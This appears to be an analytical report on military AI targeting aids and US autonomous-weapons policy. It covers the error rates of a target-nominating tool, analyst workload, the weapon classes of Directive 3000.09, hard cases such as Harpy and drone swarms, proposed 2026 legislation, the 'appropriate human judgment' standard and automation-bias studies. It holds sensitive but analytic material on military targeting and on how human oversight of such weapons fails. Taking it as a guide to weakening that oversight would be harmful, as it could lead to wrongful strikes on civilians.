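The tool correctly nominates 90 targets, but it also nominates 1 percent of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 99 things that are not lawful targets. About 52 percent of its 189 nominations are therefore wrong. A vendor is more likely to advertise the 1 percent error rate than the 52 percent figure, although both describe the same tool.

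A proper check of one nomination takes an analyst 10 minutes, so checking all 189 takes 31.5 hours. The division's two analysts work eight hours each, or 16 in total. If they look at every nomination, they can spend about five minutes on each.

The effect of losing five minutes depends on how well analysts work under pressure, which the division would have to measure. If they caught 95 percent of false nominations in ten minutes but only 80 percent in five, about 20 false nominations a day would get past them instead of 5, and each would reach the commander with an analyst's approval.

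The division can avoid this in three ways, and the concept of operations has to settle which.

| Choice | What changes | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | Four analysts provide 32 hours, enough for every nomination | Two more trained analysts |
| Slow the pace | Two analysts check 96 nominations properly | 93 nominations lapse |
| Raise the threshold | The tool finds 75 targets and wrongly flags 20 other objects, so checks take just under 16 hours | It misses 25 lawful targets instead of 10 |

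Adding staff keeps the most targets, but the division may have bought the tool to save staff. If the division slows the pace instead and the analysts take nominations in no particular order, about 44 of the 90 real targets will lapse. Working down from the highest score should lose fewer, provided that higher-scored nominations are more likely to be real targets. At these numbers, raising the threshold would make nearly four nominations in five correct, but it would also miss more real targets, and one of them could be the launcher firing at the airfield. The trade-off between missed targets and false alarms differs from tool to tool, and only testing can establish it.

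A commander could reasonably choose any of the three, or mix them. But the author shouldn't leave the question open, because then two tired analysts will settle it by hurrying.

The example also shows why a move to a new area should trigger a retest. Suppose the division moves somewhere with only 10 lawful targets among 10,000 objects, and the tool's error rates stay the same. The tool now finds 9 targets and wrongly flags about 100 other objects, so roughly one nomination in twelve is right. The analysts' workload falls from 31.5 hours to about 18, so a commander who watched only the backlog would conclude that things had improved.

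Missed targets are harder to track because nobody reviews the objects the tool doesn't flag. On the original figures, the tool leaves about 9,800 objects a day unflagged, and 10 of them are lawful targets. An analyst who checked 50 unflagged objects at random each day would find a missed target about once every three weeks. It would be more efficient to insert images of known launchers into the feed, mark them clearly in the records, and count how many the tool flags.

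### Who writes these concepts now

For weapons, the directive leaves writing the concept of operations to the organisations that develop them. These include the services, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities. They also write the experimentation strategies, so each organisation plans the trials that might change its own concept. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes the joint concepts for weapons that several services use together.

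Combatant commanders, who will fight with the weapons, have a smaller part. They must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and procedures, and they can pass operational needs up through the Chairman. The exception is Special Operations Command, a combatant command that also develops equipment and writes the concepts for using it.

The directive does not assign this work for decision aids, so users may do it themselves, as the 18th Airborne Corps largely did with the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself and bringing it into the force through doctrine, tactics and training. If the department adopted this proposal in a new directive, the services would have to write employment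 concepts for that software too.

### What Autonomous Warfare Command would change

The planned command has grown quickly. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified command", a headquarters beneath an existing combatant command, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog. The budget request at the time included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million. By 30 September Hegseth wanted a full combatant command under a four-star officer. A subordinate command would not ordinarily need its own statute, so the April plan is a plausible fallback if Congress does not act.

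Hegseth created the Project Agincourt team to set up the command within a year. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs trader, leads the team while on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that West would handle "strategic risk, resources, and scale". Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has led the development of unmanned systems, handles operational problems and use in combat. Both report directly to Hegseth.

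West and Strasiser wrote in a 30 November memo that the command's mission had been approved. They described the mission as bringing the joint force and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Vincent reports that they set a 4 December deadline for issuing guidance to the joint force and directing the services on robotics careers. Talks with Congress about the command's authorities are due by the end of the month. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", which appears to be the same idea under another name.

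None of these announcements settles who would write employment concepts. Special Operations Command is the obvious model for "service-like authorities", and a reissued directive could add the new commander to the list of authors. One headquarters could then buy a drone, write the concept for using it and send it into battle. Hegseth regards that as the point of the reform. He wants to "fuse procurement with operations" so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can adapt quickly. This arrangement would help fix problems reported from the front sooner, but it would also leave fewer people outside the organisation with a reason to object to a concept before troops rely on it.

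In a memo of 1 October, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new autonomous systems command and changes to at least six kinds of formation, including aviation and armour (Demarest 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). Within two weeks the Army was converting its Futures and Concepts Command, whose work includes writing concepts for how the Army will fight, into the new command. The new command will be the Army's component of Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers (2026) in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*. Army staff who write concepts may therefore end up answering partly to the joint commander.

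This concerns drones and robots more than headquarters software, but the two overlap. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts autonomy, AI and swarming software in the same portfolio as the vehicles. A tool that finds targets for a swarm could plausibly come under the new command, while a similar tool that finds them for artillery stayed with the Army.

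### Before fielding or during experiments

Officials and analysts disagree about when to write the concept. The directive supports writing it early, at least for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Reviewers must verify before formal development that the design and the concept of employment together account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Writing the concept early also makes it much easier to build the features it requires. For example, if analysts must be able to see the candidates the software rejected, someone has to build a screen that displays those candidates, preferably before the contractor has finished.

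Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* also calls for "even more authoritative joint warfighting concepts and doctrine", arguing that AI changes how a force should be organised as well as how fast it works. The company sells AI systems and would benefit from doctrine that assumes their use. Still, its request is some evidence that the lack of written doctrine causes problems.

The argument for writing a concept of operations during experiments is that people are poor at predicting how they will use a new tool. The developers in DASH 2 presumably did not expect to choose the wrong sensors for the weather, and an author at a desk would probably not have listed that failure in advance. Nguyen began DASH 3 sceptical and came to trust the tools more, which suggests that people may use software differently in their second week than in their first. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department takes this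 experimental approach with Swarm Forge, a competition to discover, test and scale tactics for drone swarms in repeated rounds, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth draws a similar lesson from Ukraine, where he thinks the ability to adapt matters more than any one type of drone.

Project Agincourt measures success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded, scalable solution, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). West and Strasiser also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but their measure counts a week spent working out the analysts' review times as a week's delay and omits wrongly approved targets.

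For weapons, the directive's definition of "fielding" is a workable compromise. It covers putting a weapon into operational use but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Units can revise a concept freely on a training range, but a prototype used in war counts as fielded, and if it needs senior approval, its procedures and training must be ready. The directive makes no equivalent distinction between trial and operational use for decision aids. A headquarters can try a tool in an exercise, find it useful and still be using it when a real operation begins, without anyone having decided that the trial was over.

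For decision aids, it is better to write a short concept of operations before anyone uses the tool on a real target, and to use experiments to set the numbers. Two or three pages would cover forbidden uses, approvals, the fallback plan and record-keeping, which don't depend on trial results. The alert threshold and the number of analysts do, so the author should label any early figure for either as a guess.

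Richards and Arrington make a compatible proposal that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed for different ways of organising a staff around AI. They want to know how far a staff can shrink before it becomes fragile, which a vendor's demonstration cannot show. A trial would need to run with jammed networks and missing officers, against an opponent who plants decoys. Even then, a headquarters picked for a prestigious trial would probably get better people and more help from vendors than headquarters that received the tool later.

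## Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Anyone writing a concept of operations for a weapon needs to know its class under Directive 3000.09. The class helps determine whether three senior officials must approve the weapon and how a combatant commander may use it.

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed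 drones as an example.

The main division is between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because every operator-supervised weapon is also autonomous. For example, a sailor supervising such a gun can stop it from firing but does not choose its targets.

Advanced software does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, time its own shot and steer itself to impact. CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* mentions an official who wanted hypersonic missiles to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics". Such software would not change the missile's class, however advanced it was. A buried mine that explodes under any vehicle, by contrast, arguably selects and engages a target without a computer. The directive excludes mines,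 so the question does not arise under it.

### What it means to select a target

The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher, but a person has to choose it for attack. If software finds six trucks and an operator clicks on the third, the operator has selected it. The glossary sets no minimum for how carefully the operator must look before clicking.

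An operator may also select several targets, as long as they form a "specific target group". The glossary's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target does not qualify, even a single model of tank. An officer who orders an attack on the ten tanks crossing a certain bridge has selected a group. If the officer instead orders an attack on any tank of that model east of the river, the weapon has to select its own targets, even if only ten such tanks are there.

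Just Security points out that the department has not explained how tightly bounded a group must be. The glossary gives no maximum size for a group and no time after which a selection expires.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and journalists often describe these weapons by a person's role in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets a person has chosen. A human on the loop watches and can halt an attack, and a human out of the loop does neither. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons.

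The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" match the directive's categories only loosely. "On the loop" and "out of the loop" sound like alternatives, but the directive defines supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. "In the loop" can also suggest that someone stays in control until impact, but a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous even though its operator has no further part in the attack after launch.

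The phrase has misled people who work on these weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong" and that no department policy contained such a rule. The directive even exempted from senior review some of the defences his office might have wanted.

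### Hard cases

The Department of Defense classes a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target and the missile relies on procedures that "maximize the probability" that its seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. For example, a frigate might fire such a missile at an enemy destroyer beyond the horizon. The seeker switches on only near the end of the flight, and the missile then locks on to a ship by itself. The crew might therefore hold fire until they have a recent position for the destroyer and know what other ships are nearby.

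The directive does not give a figure for that probability. A ship moving at 30 knots can be five nautical miles from its last known position after a ten-minute flight, and in a busy strait the seeker might find a tanker instead. Under the directive, hitting the tanker would be an unintended engagement, and the missile would still be classed as semi-autonomous. One could fairly argue, however, that a missile choosing between two ships is selecting its target.

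A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Its computer detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and opens fire, but a sailor can stop the gun. The gun normally needs no senior review because it protects a crewed ship from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The sailor may not have enough time to supervise the gun. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, first tracked six kilometres away, arrives in 20 seconds. Within that time, the sailor would have to notice that the gun had mistakenly picked a friendly aircraft and stop it before it did unacceptable damage. If the sailor can't realistically do this, the gun is still autonomous, but it does not seem to meet the definition of an operator-supervised weapon. The directive does not specify how much time is enough.

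The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that attacks radars. According to CSIS, in its autonomous mode it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, comparing the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it dives on the source. The Harpy is autonomous in this mode because its operators choose the area and the types of radar but not the particular radar it attacks. Its manufacturer acknowledges this. The Harpy is a fairly simple autonomous weapon that needs no machine learning.

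Just Security is slightly more cautious, calling the Harpy "arguably" autonomous. A commander might send it against one known radar, in an area where no other radar on its list is operating, and reasonably claim to have selected the target. The homing missile counts as semi-autonomous for the same reason. The claim becomes less convincing the longer the Harpy stays in the air, since another radar may arrive or switch on. For a long patrol over a wide area, "autonomous" is clearly the better description.

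Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous because a person selects each target.

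Whether the drone's unused ability should count remains disputed, and the answer may depend on documents that outsiders rarely see. The directive treats the whole weapon as autonomous if the department intends to use an autonomous mode at all, even if one unit always asks for consent. Otherwise, the drone can stay in the semi-autonomous class.

The hardest case is a hypothetical from Just Security. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm counts as a semi-autonomous weapon at launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

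On one reading, the swarm may hunt down the tanks because they are the ones the operator selected. On the other, the group no longer exists, so a swarm searching for individual tanks is selecting its own targets. By the time the swarm launches, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres from where the aircraft saw it, somewhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area grows during the flight and may contain other tanks.

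On the more persuasive reading, the swarm can attack the tanks that the operator selected only if a surveillance drone has followed each one since the brigade chose the formation. Otherwise, it can only look for vehicles of the right type, which the glossary does not accept as a specific target group. Limiting the search to a small area would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong tank, but the remaining tanks would still not be a group that somebody had selected. Under the directive's rule on attacks that a weapon cannot complete as intended, the swarm would have to send new images to the brigade and wait or, if the enemy is jamming the link, abandon the attack.

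### Technical capability or intended use

The disagreement over the Altius comes partly from the glossary's wording. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that could attack on its own but always waits for an operator's consent fits both definitions.

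Elsewhere the directive mostly relies on intended use. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous, and so avoid senior review, if the department does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. Department guidance must require officials to record that judgment before formal development, and they should do so again before fielding. Combatant commanders need specific approval before they modify such a weapon, or change how they use it, in a way that would require senior review.

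The choice of test affects some weapons much more than others.

| Weapon | If capability decides | If intended use decides |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile that locks on after launch | Arguably autonomous, since its seeker can settle on a ship by itself | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun with an automatic mode | Autonomous, even while a sailor aims and fires it | Autonomous, if the Navy intends to use the automatic mode |
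| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous on its usual radar-hunting missions |
| Drone that waits for consent | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if nobody intends to let it attack alone |
| Swarm able to search for scattered tanks | Autonomous | Depends on whether the department intends it to search |

A capability test is easier to check because testers can examine what a weapon does without human consent, and the result does not change when a commander issues new orders. The test would also force a review of dormant autonomous functions before a war made them tempting to use.

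However, it might cover too many weapons. Many ordinary homing missiles could require senior review, which would take time and attention away from weapons that are more likely to attack the wrong target. Developers might also leave autonomy out of the version they submit and add it in a later software update. Officials would then have to decide whether a weapon "can" do something that requires an update.

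Classifying weapons by intended use is closer to how forces operate, since the same drone may need an operator's consent to attack near a town but not over open sea. Just Security takes roughly this view, arguing that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity. But a unit may be able to reverse that choice by changing a setting. If jamming cut the link between drones and their operators during a war, commanders would have a strong reason to switch off the consent step. They would need approval to do so, but if officials had classed the drone as semi-autonomous, its ability to attack alone would never have gone through senior review.

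Intended use is also difficult for outsiders to verify, as with Turkey's Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Outsiders could learn the drone's capabilities by examining it, but not which of them its users allowed in Libya.

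Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the department that it had not. If weapons are classified by their intended use, such a statement could be true even if the military had a large stock of drones that could attack on their own after a change of settings.

A reasonable compromise would be to treat a weapon as autonomous if a unit in the field can switch on an autonomous mode, whatever the unit's current orders. The directive comes fairly close to this by covering weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But a developer could still argue that a mode does not count if the department has no plans to use it.

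### Proposals to change the definitions in 2026

While the directive's update was still pending, proposals to tighten the 2023 definitions came from outside experts and from members of Congress.

Just Security opposes a complete rewrite. It wants the department to explain how the definitions apply to existing weapons and what happens to a specific target group in cases like the scattered tanks. A time limit on the operator's selection, or a rule that someone must keep track of each target, would settle many such cases. Either would also rule out some attacks, particularly against an enemy who scatters as soon as a drone appears.

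Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. It keeps the directive's phrase "select and engage" but has no separate semi-autonomous class. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" with nobody supervising it before the military could field it. This wording is close to a capability test, so it would probably cover a drone that could attack alone, even if its operators always had to consent. The bill expressly does not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, which would protect the ship's gun from a ban.

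Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced four days later, broadens the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. Because of the "or", a weapon would need only one of those abilities to qualify. A homing missile fired at a chosen destroyer would therefore be autonomous, because it engages the ship without further help. The missile would also fit the semi-autonomous class that the bill keeps for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected.

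The overlap would matter less than under the directive, because Schiff's bill applies its design rules to weapons in both classes if they use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. It would also require senior approval for these weapons, with some exceptions. Still, a law that puts one missile in two classes would probably cause disputes over any rule that applied to only one class.

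The bill would put the directive's definition of a specific target group into law almost word for word, including the exclusion of general classes and types. That would stop the department from loosening the definition on its own, but it would not settle what happens when a group breaks up. Under a separate rule, unmanned weapons that lose communications could not select and engage targets, groups, classes or types "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

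This would bar the tank-hunting swarm from attacking a different formation after jamming began, but it would not settle the dispute over the original tanks. The rule's effect on the Harpy is less clear. Because the rule mentions classes and types, an operator could perhaps select a type of radar in advance and let the drone keep hunting after losing contact. But the definition of a specific target group does not allow selection by type, so the two provisions could conflict. Schiff presumably did not intend the safeguard to let the drone keep hunting this way, and clearer wording could rule it out.

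*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June included parts of Kelly's bill, but that the committee mainly followed a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and require ways for operators to supervise a weapon and stop it. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave more of the detail to the department. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July.

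As the 90-day deadline for the directive approached, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argued that better definitions would not be enough and that human control should be hardcoded. Hardcoding it would largely settle how to classify a drone like the Altius. If the drone could not attack without a signal from its operator, it would be semi-autonomous whether classification depended on capability or intended use. But an enemy could then stop it from attacking by jamming the signal, and one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons is to operate without reliable communications.

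## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to steer a weapon by hand or approve each strike, so a fixed requirement for human control would go well beyond current policy.

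The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon complies if it lets people exercise judgment, whether or not they do. A separate paragraph of the Department of Defense directive covers their conduct. It requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. An operator who approved every strike without looking would break the rule on care even if the weapon met the design requirement.

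According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the operational environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then act alone. For example, before launching a loitering munition that hits any rocket launcher it recognises in a certain valley, the commander has to judge whether the valley contains anything the software could mistake for a launcher, how long the munition should search, and whether stopping the rocket fire is worth the risk. After launch, the munition can dive on a target without anyone's approval.

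The standard formally covers only weapons. For a decision aid such as Maven, the nearest equivalent is the first of the department's AI ethical principles, under which personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. That principle leaves "appropriate" just as open to interpretation.

### Why the United States kept the term flexible

The fullest official explanation is in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the United States submitted to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper describes "appropriate" as flexible because no single level of judgment suits every case. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

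The appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes low. The paper's examples are the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence system, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The United States expects more such cases as the technology improves.

The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends. Automation can give the operator more time to think by taking over basic tasks, and it can even improve results by taking control away. For example, the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

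That last example is a bit too easy, because no pilot wants to hit a mountain and the software only has to carry out an intention that everybody shares. Software that has to decide whether a truck in a valley is a launcher, and whether to destroy it with a family parked nearby, may be wrong about what its commander would want.

People can exercise some judgment in advance, though. The paper describes one weapon confined to an area that is itself a military target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, and another that attacks only sources of a signature civilians don't produce, such as the emissions of a military radar. These limits work well where they apply, but they don't help much with a rocket launcher built on an ordinary truck and parked among other trucks.

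Critics object that the term is so flexible it could justify almost anything. Human Rights Watch says neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks with AI, but it doesn't detail what that would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

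In 2024 the United States described to the UN draft articles that come closer to a test. It had proposed them with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Under the articles, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

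The draft articles concern the law of war and do not define the directive's phrase, but applying their three factors produces sensible results. A ship's gun performs well against a missile 20 seconds away, there is no good manual alternative, and the crew cannot wait. The commander with the loitering munition has two days to stop the rocket fire. If an operator could do the same job by using a drone with a video link to choose the truck, it would be much harder to call the unsupervised munition appropriate. It would be easier if the enemy were jamming the link or the launcher were about to fire again.

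The United States argues against firmer standards on the grounds that technology would soon make them obsolete. That is a fair objection to technical standards, such as how sharp an operator's video must be, but a weaker one to requiring officials to write down, for each weapon, which judgments people make, when they make them and what they need to know. Such a requirement would not become outdated, and it would answer much of Human Rights Watch's complaint.

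### Judgment or meaningful human control

The main rival phrase is "meaningful human control", which US policies do not use. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, bans autonomous weapons that target people, and requires such control over the rest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, asked for control over the selection of targets and over "every individual attack".

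The best argument for "control" is that it covers both the decision and the physical means of carrying it out. Suppose a ceasefire begins while the loitering munition is over the valley. The commander may correctly judge that the attack must stop, but cannot act on that judgment without a way to call the munition back. The 2018 US paper itself counts an attack on an authorised target as potentially unintended if a ceasefire began after the authorisation.

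Human Rights Watch (2016) also pointed to precedent, citing the bans on mines, biological weapons and chemical weapons as signs of the importance of control in disarmament law. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, held in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force for ethical as well as legal reasons.

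The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because, it argues, control is only a means to an end. The law of war protects civilians by requiring attackers to distinguish them from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, but it sets no general standard for how people control weapons. The operator of a homing missile has less control after launch than someone dropping a bomb by hand would need, yet the missile is more likely to hit the chosen target. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) adds that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use. The word "control" draws attention to the moment of firing, so people using it could overlook the programmer who chose what the weapon looks for.

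The American delegation also noted complaints that "meaningful" is subjective, but "appropriate" is subjective too. The think tank CNAS (2016) told delegates at the same talks that human involvement was essential whichever adjective people used. It added that this involvement need not mean supervising a weapon in real time, and cruise missiles already fly without such supervision.

In practice the two sides are closer than their terms suggest. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three widely accepted forms of control: limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on where it operates, and interaction with a person during use. The US examples of a radar signature and a boundary around a headquarters would count as control on this view. The United States has also accepted a 2023 consensus report which found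 that complying with the law of war requires control over weapons, though it adds that software can supply that control.

The remaining dispute is whether there should be a minimum level of human involvement that no commander or official may go below. The campaigners' demand for control over every individual attack would set one, and depending on what counts as an attack, it could rule out the ship's gun in automatic mode. The American phrase sets no minimum but is better than the campaigners' demand at ruling out an operator who approves everything. Even so, the ceasefire shows why someone with good judgment still needs a means of control.

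### The argument from human approval

Defenders of decision aids usually point out that a person approves each strike. That approval makes the tool safe only if the person has enough time to check, information that did not come from the tool, an understanding of how the tool goes wrong, and the freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, approval can turn into the button-pressing that the 2018 US paper warned about.

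If each of the four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold at once only about two times in three. In practice they probably fail together, because the staff of a headquarters under attack have less time, fewer working sources and less patience with people who object.

Time is the condition most obviously at risk. The ICRC (2019) told the UN talks that a person supervising a weapon needs enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. It warned that supervision can still fail because the operator trusts the machine too much, loses track of the situation or comes to feel that the machine shares the moral responsibility.

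Israel's use of the Lavender software in Gaza is the best-known example of hurried approval, though the facts are still disputed. If the 10 percent error rate that +972 Magazine reported held for everyone the software flagged, it wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The Israeli military replied in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

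Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt the reports that operators had only seconds. Based on later press coverage, they think the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote to a study on another subject, and their evidence, like the reports they doubt, comes from the press.

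The two accounts are compatible because commanders could accept a high error rate and analysts could then hurry their reviews. If the threshold mattered most, the important judgment came before any analyst opened a file, and giving each analyst a few more minutes would not have changed the error rate that commanders were willing to tolerate.

Independent information is harder to get than it sounds. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

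Ramos had several sources, but they may not have been independent, because men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy in a moving figure. Similarly, a map, an alert and a ranked list on a screen can look like separate sources when they all draw on one old database.

Two checkers who each miss one false target in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If the same blurred images fool them both, they will still miss one in ten, even though the file shows two approvals.

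Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill, at least in ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. He thinks software that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His own story complicates the case for human judgment, since an experienced officer with elite troops got it wrong. It more strongly supports using software to look for reasons to doubt a target rather than to find more targets.

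### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have studied the third condition, understanding the tool's errors, the most. Automation bias can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher the tool did not flag. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation.

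*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. In 2022, the researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail.

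After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also randomly described the adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or still going through both. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

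Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched 23 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and the results were consistent with this. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as well tested.

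These effects are modest. The researchers' model of all the rounds explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who switched. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because a decision aid is meant to help people change wrong answers to right ones. Participants got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser claiming extensive training.

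Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with a public sample of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the public sample. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public sample clearly leaned toward agreeing.

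The researchers conclude that cadets are better calibrated, meaning that their trust better matches the tool's reliability, and suggest that military education may help. They may be right, but a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the young civilians. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to take advice, and Horowitz and Kahn had earlier found that participants who did better in practice switched less. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and they were surveyed three years apart, before and after ChatGPT's release.

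The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. These figures come from a breakdown that puts the cadets' average switching rate at about 6.5 percent, evidently on a different base. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good training, and in real life an officer should trust a tested tool more.

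But in the experiment, the description of the testing did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice regardless of it. The cadets believed the description anyway. Honest test results would help officers like them, but a vendor's brochure or results from an earlier version of the software would badly mislead them.

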